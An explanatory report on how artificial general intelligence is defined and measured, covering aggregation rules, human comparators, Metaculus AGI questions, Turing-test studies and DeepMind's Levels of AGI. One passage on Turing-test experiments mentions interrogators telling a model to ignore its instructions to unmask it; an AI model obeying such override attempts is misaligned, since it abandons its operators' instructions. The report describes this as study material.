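# Defining artificial general intelligence: human-level and frontier-model thresholds in forecasting and policy

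## What must a usable definition of AGI specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one job, such as filtering spam. Definitions differ on how well it must perform and on which tasks. These differences matter outside research because forecasters predict when AGI will arrive, companies name it as their goal, and some contracts make certain rights depend on its arrival. Checking whether AGI has arrived requires an operational definition, which states the required performance as tests or observations so that different people can apply it and get the same answer.

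### The origin of the term

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, so long as they could replace people.

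Few people noticed this use of the phrase, and others reinvented it a few years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin "in 2002 or so" under the working title "Real AI". That title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001.) The book's definition required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones unknown to the system when it was created. It doesn't mention human performance, so the two earliest definitions already differ on whether AGI should be measured against people.

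Some researchers welcomed the name AGI as a return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that it was a pejorative because it cast everyone with a narrower aim as doing lesser work.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm for twenty years. The policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that the term served to distinguish AGI from the narrow systems of the day, which read zip codes or caught card fraud, and that every version of AGI lay in roughly the same direction. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared this in June 2026 to driving towards the Bay Area. A driver can steer by the region's name from far away but needs to know which town once they get close.

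An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, used a trip to New York in the same way but drew a stronger conclusion, that disagreement over what AGI means is itself a sign that it is near. A reader replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like. That reply seems right, because disagreement shows that a target is vague, and a vague target can be near or far. Toner has a better reason for thinking that the details now matter. AI capabilities are jagged, very strong in some areas and weak in others, so definitions that once seemed likely to be met together may be met years apart.

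Forecasts of AGI can vary widely with the wording of the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of that gap is real, since automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, and part probably comes from how respondents react to different phrasings. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

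### Five things to write down

A checkable definition fixes five things:

- the tasks;
- the comparator, meaning the people or the AI model whose performance sets the bar;
- the aggregation rule, which turns many task results into one verdict;
- the test conditions, including cost, time, tools and the reliability demanded;
- the judge, who applies all this and announces the result.

Everyday definitions of AGI leave most of these details unspecified. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which humans and which tasks the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" refers to, and with what access and effort. Two readers who answer these questions differently can disagree about whether a system is AGI even if they agree about everything it does.

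Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ a probability distribution over them, Π a measure of performance and B a budget of resources. Majumdar argues that the claim is undefined, rather than false, unless all four are specified. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in μ can reverse the verdict, because the change can introduce tasks that the system fails. How easily this happens depends on how scores are aggregated. If scores run from 0 to 1, shifting one percent of the probability moves an average by at most 0.01, so the verdict can change only if the system's average is within 0.01 of the threshold. If the rule requires success on every task, giving any probability to a task the system fails is enough to turn a pass into a failure.

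Definitions usually specify tasks through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) specifies more. Its test battery has eight components, including a target quality for each task, a rule for drawing tasks at random, deliberate changes to page layouts, and a record of what each attempt costs. A system may have seen the answers to a fixed test in training, so Burnell and colleagues want private tasks in a variety of formats. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes the tasks and leaves testers to use the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition last longer, but two testers may choose different tests.

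### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose a system takes five tests and scores 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5 times the human score on them. Has it reached human level?

| Aggregation rule | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of at least 1.0 | 1.16 | Pass |
| Most tasks at 1.0 or above | 4 of 5 | Pass |
| Average of at least 1.0, with each score capped at 1.0 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Every task at 1.0 or above | Lowest score 0.5 | Fail |

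The system is the same in every row. Under the plain average, it would still score 1.06 even with a zero on the fifth test. Capping each score prevents very high scores on some tests from making up for low scores on others. The weights also affect whether the system passes. If the fifth test counts for more than about 39 percent of the total and the other four share the rest equally, the uncapped average drops below 1.0 and the system fails.

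Averaging the ratios of system scores to human scores also distorts the result, because a system can raise its average most on tasks that people find hard. If people score 80 on a test marked out of 100, a system's ratio cannot exceed 1.25, but if they score 20, it can reach 5.

Majumdar's "tail-robust" score is a compromise between averaging across tasks and requiring a system to pass every one. It is the highest level that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks. With five equally likely tasks and δ = 0.2, the system here has to reach the level on four of them, so it scores 1.1 and passes. At δ = 0.1 it has to reach the level on all five, so it scores 0.5 and fails. Choosing δ means deciding on what share of tasks a "general" system may be weak.

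Burnell and colleagues propose a profile rather than a single total. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, it shows what percentage of a human sample the system outperforms. A yes-or-no rule still needs a cut-off, and they give some examples, such as scoring above the human median on all ten. The simplest way to score each faculty is to combine the results of its tasks, so the profile still involves some averaging within faculties.

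Uneven scores like these are normal. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes current AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. It rejects the AGI label by a standard close to the last row of the table, which requires that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

### Test conditions and the judge

Those five scores also depend on how the testers ran the tests. A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this resembles concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. They also want human participants to have the same instructions and access to tools, so if the system has a web browser, the people should have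 one too.

A usable definition of AGI must specify how reliably a system has to succeed. A system that completes a task on 80 percent of independent attempts passes 99.97 percent of the time if it needs just one success in five tries, but 33 percent of the time if it must succeed on all five. The definition must also limit time and other resources, because these limits can change the result too. Majumdar's budget covers computation, memory, practice examples, elapsed time and calls to outside tools. A system that matches an expert only after a month of computation may pass or fail solely because of the time limit.

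A negative result can also mislead, because a paper reporting that "AI cannot do X" may have tested a weaker model from the previous year without tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, separates three sources of error: an outdated model, a weaker model from the same family, and a configuration that fails to bring out what the model can do.

Human performance on benchmarks is often poorly documented. A human baseline is the measured score of a specified group of people on a benchmark, and without one nobody can calculate ratios like those above. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the 101 benchmark reports behind a widely used toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for its participants, though other kinds of benchmark may do better. Time limits matter because a score from people in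 a hurry sets a different threshold from a score from people with unlimited time. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, what expertise and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's.

The last item, who judges, is the one that definitions most often omit. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict and who may revise the threshold. A company's claim to have met the definition is weak evidence if the company profits from it, though the claim may be correct. The judge also needs access to the system. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that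 developed it, and when it is later deployed in products. An outside judge may learn of the capability before deployment only if the company allows it.

Majumdar proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI, in the formal sense, without ever making a mistake or leaving a case undecided. The theorem concerns procedures that must work for every possible agent over unlimited tasks, so it does not rule out more limited tests. A judge with a finite list of tests can certify that one system passed them on a given day. Any conclusion about its abilities on other tasks is an inference, as it is when a person passes an exam.

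### Humans, a named model or the frontier

The comparator can be one of three kinds. A human-level threshold compares a system's performance with that of a specified group of people, as the AGI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus mostly do. A named-model threshold compares the system with one identified model, as in the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. A moving-frontier threshold compares it with whichever models are the most advanced at the time of the test. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

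Only a comparison with humans can show parity with people, and it does so only for the tasks tested, so it does not establish generality by itself. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A definition therefore needs separate requirements for level and breadth. Majumdar objects that "human" is not a fixed quantity, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. That is a good reason to specify the comparison group, but a weaker reason to give up the comparison, because a numerical threshold with no human reference still needs some other justification.

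A named model is much easier to use as a reference than a human baseline. Testers don't need to recruit participants, and they can run both systems on the same tasks under the same settings for as long as the older model remains available. But the result is evidence only of relative progress. If the reference model scores 0.30 of the human level on a task and a new system scores 0.45, the new system scores 50 percent higher but still reaches less than half the human level. If all the tasks are programming tasks, the comparison also provides no evidence of breadth. To show that a system is "as good as a person" and not just "better than GPT-4", someone has to measure people on the same tasks, and the claim then depends on that human baseline.

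A threshold based on the moving frontier has the same limitation, and it also changes over time. Sarma and colleagues recount that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between November 17 and December 11, 2025, and that each briefly claimed top positions on benchmarks before the next one overtook it. A system that surpassed "the most advanced models" in mid-November could have fallen behind them by mid-December without changing. Such a rule therefore needs to specify a date and a way of deciding which models count. Its advantage is that the threshold stays current, which suits a rule meant to cover the newest systems.

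Benchmarks also saturate, which limits comparisons between models more than comparisons with people. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that any model has reached. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise, and by this measure nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation. The exact share is uncertain. When they changed how strongly test size affects the noise estimate, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but most benchmarks moved to a different one of their five grades of saturation. They also stress that human-level scores do not imply saturation, since models that have all passed the human score can still differ measurably from one another. A rule can still use a saturated benchmark with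 a good human baseline to determine whether a system outperforms people, but not whether it outperforms its closest rivals.

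## What do the Metaculus questions on AGI test?

The most often quoted dates for when forecasters expect AGI come from two Metaculus questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened in January. Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, wrote a harder version, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which opened that August. Each question sets a human-level threshold by listing four tests and requiring a single system to pass all four.

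The wording of the weak question survives in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy credited to Our World in Data. Barnett's wording appears in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI (Barnett) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
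| Language and knowledge | 90% on a Winograd-style test | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large question-and-answer test |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Action | All 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge, within 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 |
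| Who can do each task | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader must work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. In 2016, the 75th percentile score in mathematics was 600. By definition, most students score below the 75th percentile, which seems to conflict with the claim that a typical college-educated person would find every task easy.

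Barnett's question-and-answer test is the dataset now known as MMLU, which has 57 subjects. The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark. The robot may use any suitable arms and hands, but it has to follow instructions written for people. It needs to complete the assembly only once.

The question's detailed criteria have changed at least once. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which saved a copy of Barnett's question in March 2026, includes the 90 percent average on MMLU but no minimum for each subject. Without the minimum, a system could score zero in one subject and still pass by averaging 91.6 percent in the other 56, whereas with it, a system would fail for scoring 74 percent in a single subject. One argument for dropping the minimum is that it makes the result depend on the subject with the least accurate answer key. If more than a quarter of the listed answers in one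 subject were wrong, a system that always answered correctly would fail.

### Has an AI passed the Turing test that the weak question requires?

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test for chatbots, and no program ever won its silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, reconstructs the rules from the 2018 contest, which had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

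The post's author thought this was the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. The author also noted that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by bad luck. If nobody can tell the bot from a person, each judge picks it as the human half the time, so it fools at least two of the four judges in only about 69 percent of contests.

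The best evidence that an AI can do this comes from two papers by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two experiments, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added a third with longer conversations. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers for the first two. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they believed was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

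The AI's instructions strongly affected the results. In one version, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time with the persona and 36 percent without it. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time with the persona and 38 percent without it.

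We can convert these rates into chances of winning silver if we assume the four judges decide independently and are no better than the study's participants.

| AI witness | Time limit | Share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI | Chance of fooling at least two judges out of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 94% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 81% |
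| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 23% |

ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They could, but ELIZA would still win silver in nearly one contest out of four. A single win under the Loebner rules would therefore prove little, so the Metaculus criterion depends heavily on the word "reliably", but it doesn't specify a success rate.

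Real Loebner judges might have done better than these participants, since the judges had 25 minutes with each pair and the forum post describes them as experts. To test the effect of time, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new online workers. Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59 percent of its games and LLaMa in 56 percent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier results did not depend on time pressure, but their data leave some doubt. LLaMa, the only language model in both the short and long games, fell from 65 percent with online workers at five minutes to 56 percent at 15, and ELIZA fell from 27 to 17 percent. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are consistent with extra time helping the interrogator.

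The effect of expertise is harder to assess. Participants who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the AI. But interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, such as by telling it to ignore them. An experienced judge would know to try these tactics. Jones and Bergen list testing expert judges and paying participants for correct answers as future work.

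The test also rewards behavior that has little to do with ability. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. The forum post quotes Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the 2018 contest, as saying that giving the exact population of Norway is useful but doesn't sound human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing*, Bergen says the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". A system that passes may be hiding some of the abilities that the SAT and the Winograd test are meant to measure.

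The best models could probably meet the silver standard by 2025, at least with lay judges. The same can't yet be said of Barnett's version, which lasts eight times as long as the longest games in the study, adds images and audio, and instructs judges to ask questions that favor the humans. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a high-quality Turing test, also objected that the games were short, but still took the five-minute result as strong evidence that a full pass was close. As of October 2025, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029.

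### The Winograd, SAT and Atari tests

The evidence on the other tests is more informal. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser, describes the SAT, Winograd and Turing tests as saturated long ago and only the Atari game as unbeaten. It also mistakenly includes a two-hour Turing test in the weak question, when that test is part of Barnett's question. Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reached the same conclusion about the four tests in February 2026. Neither source gives scores for the exact tests named in the question. The conclusion is still easy to accept for the Winograd and SAT tests, since current models can easily handle short common-sense puzzles and school mathematics.

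To pass the SAT test, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, where practice exams are common. A model could therefore get every question right and still not qualify, or people outside the company might be unable to check whether it does. The condition made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorized answers, but it now excludes models for a reason that has little to do with their mathematical ability.

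Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from the 1980s, is difficult for a different reason. The player explores a maze of rooms full of traps and keys and scores points only after long runs of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no sign that it is on the right track. The Operator post attributes the difficulty to these sparse rewards and predicts that newer systems that build an internal model of the game will cope with them.

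The 100-hour limit, equal to two and a half working weeks, means the Atari test measures learning speed. A program that needs years of simulated play fails even if it ends up playing perfectly. The system must also work from the screen and the standard controls. It's less clear whether a language model could pass if it had already read a guide to all 24 rooms. The SAT test restricts earlier exposure to the exam, but the Atari test has no rule about guides. The phrase "just visual inputs" could exclude such help, or it could cover only what the system receives while playing.

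### Why the weak question stayed open

Even if most of the tests are within reach, one reason the weak question hadn't resolved is that the Loebner Prize, the contest behind its Turing test, no longer exists. The organizers dropped the panel of judges in 2019 and have not held the contest since. This had already affected a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which Metaculus opened in September 2021 and resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month later. The weak question can still resolve because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, which someone else could hold, though nobody is obliged to.

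The "unified" clause is another obstacle. One system must have all four abilities, and they must be connected closely enough that it can discuss its own work, such as by describing how it solved a mathematics question or how far it has got in the game. The clause is meant to rule out a bundle of specialist programs presented as one system. That was a natural worry in 2020, when the best game-playing programs couldn't hold a conversation. The distinction is harder to draw with today's systems. Suppose a language model writes and trains a small program that plays Montezuma's Revenge, then describes what the program is doing. Some readers would call that a single system using a tool, while others would call it two systems. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and unified-system requirements.

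The results so far also come from different systems under different conditions. GPT-4.5 has the strongest Turing-test result, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the time Jones and Bergen ran their longer games, so they used GPT-5. Outside researchers can no longer give GPT-4.5 the other three tests. A newer model would very likely do better on the SAT, but someone would have to show that it can also imitate a person and learn the game. The question allows a credible statement by the developer in place of a demonstration, so a company could resolve the question with an announcement. Companies have little to gain from spending weeks on a forty-year-old game to resolve a forecasting question, which may be why none has done so.

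### What the dates have done

The community median is the date by which forecasters collectively give the question a 50 percent chance of resolving. The ranges below cover the middle half of the combined forecast.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
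| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The last row comes from a copy of Metaculus dated October 2026, although a listing with the same figures is dated July. If October is right, forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public. That would be possible because the resolution date is the day someone first describes the system in public, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later.

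Earlier changes were much larger. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median on Barnett's question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, as of 2023. It has since stayed within a few years of 2031. Between February 2025 and Metaculus' June 2026 figures, the weak question's median moved at least 18 months later, although only about 16 months passed. AI models improved quickly over that period, so the median should not have moved later if the question measured general ability alone. It probably did because forecasters noticed that nobody was running the remaining tests, though some may also have lowered their expectations of AI.

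### Do these questions only forecast their own fine print?

Critics often say that forecasts on the weak question predict only when its resolution criteria will be met. That date depends on when the last of the four abilities arrives and how long it then takes someone to demonstrate all four in one system. Neither event has to coincide with the arrival of anything people would call AGI.

Requiring a system to pass all four tests makes this worse. Suppose each test has an 80 percent chance of having been passed by some date. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four have been passed is only 41 percent. If they are always passed or failed together, it is 80 percent. In 2020 a forecaster could reasonably expect AI to pass them at about the same time, but its progress across them has been uneven. Once three tests have effectively been passed, a forecast of the whole list is mostly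 a forecast of the remaining test, which in this case is an old video game.

Another Metaculus forecast points to the same problem. The median estimate for how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear is 28 months. Added to the weak AGI median of September 2027, that gives roughly January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for Barnett's. Still, it would be odd to expect superintelligence before general AI. The order makes much more sense if Barnett's question is forecasting when someone will publish a demonstration of one system completing a model car assembly, a two-hour Turing test and two benchmarks at the required scores.

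The resolution criteria can also be too easy to satisfy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the worry that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, might meet Barnett's criteria. The market gave a 76 percent chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve the name AGI. That number deserves little weight because the market is tiny and its creator decides the answer. But the worry is sound, because a fixed list of criteria favors systems built to pass it.

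Defenders of the questions reply that a forecast can be scored only if its terms are defined precisely. A forecaster who predicts "AGI by 2030" without a definition can claim to be right whatever happens. For example, the creator of the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 borrowed the name of the Metaculus question but made the result depend on agreement among industry experts. One trader wanted to bet but declined, arguing that industry experts are biased and that the creator should have written down a definition.

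That reply justifies having fine print, but it doesn't justify reading the result as a date for AGI, because a precise question can still measure the wrong thing. A list of tests is useful only while its unmet items represent the ability people care about, and those of the weak question now do so poorly. Barnett's question has held up better. A robot that built an intricate model from a printed manual would show a skill that the question's other three tests don't measure, and two hours of hostile questioning would reveal weaknesses that five minutes of small talk would miss. The two benchmark scores are the requirements most likely to become formalities.

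### Two bets that use other tests

People who make private bets face the same choice, but they have fewer people to satisfy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the test conversation will take place by text message, as people understood online chat in 2001. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, will organize the test. No other Turing test counts, so Jones and Bergen's result can't settle the bet, however strong it is.

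Naming an organizer avoids the weak question's dependence on a defunct contest, but it also makes the outcome depend on a single event. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* discuss a pass mark of two judges out of three, and one wondered whether a committee would want more data. With so few judges, luck greatly affects the result, as it did under the Loebner rules.

Forecasts of the bet's outcome have differed widely. When that Manifold market opened, Manifold reported a Metaculus forecast of about 88 percent for a pass before 2030. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing* showed a related market at 52 percent for a pass by the end of 2029. The two figures come from different crowds at different times, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording.

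Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose a broader list. At the end of 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. The eight-out-of-ten rule is the same compromise as Majumdar's tail-robust score with a tolerance of 20 percent, so failing a single item, such as an old Atari game, can't decide the result.

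*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 commentary by the research firm Forrester, argues that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by citing them. The first criticism is fair, since hardly anyone wins a Nobel or a Pulitzer, and a system could match most people at most things without coming close. The second is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage had fixed the list almost two years earlier. Their tasks are closer than Montezuma's Revenge to what people hope for or fear from AGI, but there is no score for "Pulitzer-caliber" writing, so the two sides need judges whose taste they both trust.

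## Which humans does "human-level" mean?

The two Metaculus questions use different people as the standard. The weak question uses tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily, while Barnett's only requires that some humans can do each task. Company definitions are vaguer. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google and Microsoft also compare AI with humans in general. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person, an average over everyone, or humanity as a whole.

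From the lowest bar to the highest, the comparators in use are roughly these:

- an unskilled person;
- the median adult among those who have the skill;
- a college-educated adult, or the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI*;
- a person at the 90th percentile, such as the 90th-percentile professional in the LEAP survey of AI experts, or at the 99th;
- the best individual;
- a large organization, or all humans together.

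The order depends partly on the task. A well-educated adult probably writes better essays than the median adult who can write, but is much worse at plumbing than the median plumber.

Some authors give each bar its own name. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that opposes building AGI, uses "weak" AGI for general-purpose AI that performs at average human level and "partial" AGI for AI that performs most tasks at expert level. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level.

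### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known scale of this kind is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Online workers doing tasks for a computer system |
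| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
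| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The examples are now old. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AI has since proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, in a proof written for the proof checker Lean.

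"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The paper doesn't apply this rule consistently. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people can't draw well. DALL-E 2 might have ranked lower if it had been compared only with people who can.

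The scale also leaves open how many tasks a system must master to count as general. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Elsewhere they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark, which could be a much smaller share. They don't propose a benchmark, but they want a "living" one, to which testers keep adding tasks. They would not grant a system a level if testers found things that people can typically do and the system can't. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the split between narrow and general with several grades of generality, one of which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains.

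Morris and colleagues also place other definitions on their scale. They match Legg's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, with Competent, which requires the 50th percentile. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Virtuoso, which requires the 99th. Both definitions refer simply to people or humans, without specifying a percentile.

DeepMind has since changed both the middle and the top of the scale. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues presented their profile of ten mental faculties as a way to measure progress, which the Levels had only described. Their comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly high school), whether or not they have the skill being tested. They also launched a public contest to build the tests, because few good ones exist for faculties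 such as attention, learning and social cognition.

A few months later, Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for artificial superintelligence, describing it as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. "Levels of AGI" requires such a system to outperform every individual, which is easier because an organization can divide work among specialists and check their results. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote all three papers, so even the same researchers have used different comparators within three years.

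### What the percentiles mean as scores

Suppose people's scores on a task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score z standard deviations above the mean is then 100 + 15z.

| Bar | z | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50th percentile | 0 | 100 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 119 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 135 |
| Even chance of beating the best of 1,000 people | 3.20 | 148 |

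For the last row, a system that outscores a share p of the population beats all of 1,000 randomly chosen people with probability p^1000. That probability is one half when p is about 0.9993, which corresponds to a z of 3.20.

The "best human" bar therefore depends on how many people the testers recruit. The same calculation gives 122 for the best of ten people and 137 for the best of 100. The bar also varies by chance. In four out of five samples of 1,000 people, the top score falls between 143 and 156, while the sample's 99th percentile usually stays within two or three points of 135. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the sample maximum because its uncertainty is difficult to quantify.

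Restricting the comparison to skilled people can matter more than the choice of percentile. If only the top tenth of adults count as skilled, the median skilled adult is at the 95th percentile of all adults and scores 125. A Competent system would then need a higher score than a system at the 90th percentile of the general population.

### Almost nobody is at human level at everything

Half of all people are at or above the median in any one skill. If ten skills were independent, so that ability in one did not predict ability in the others, the share at or above the median in all ten would be (1/2)^10, or one person in 1,024. The share in the top tenth in all ten would be (1/10)^10, or one in ten billion, which is less than one person in the current world population of about eight billion.

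Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so real skills are not independent. The table shows how much this matters if scores are normally distributed and every pair of skills has the same correlation.

| Correlation between skills | At or above the median in all ten | In the top tenth in all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10 billion |
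| 0.3 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 620 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

Even a modest correlation between skills makes all-round ability far more common, but people who have it remain a small minority. The correlation is probably weaker for skills that take years of training, because someone who spends a decade learning surgery can't spend that time learning law.

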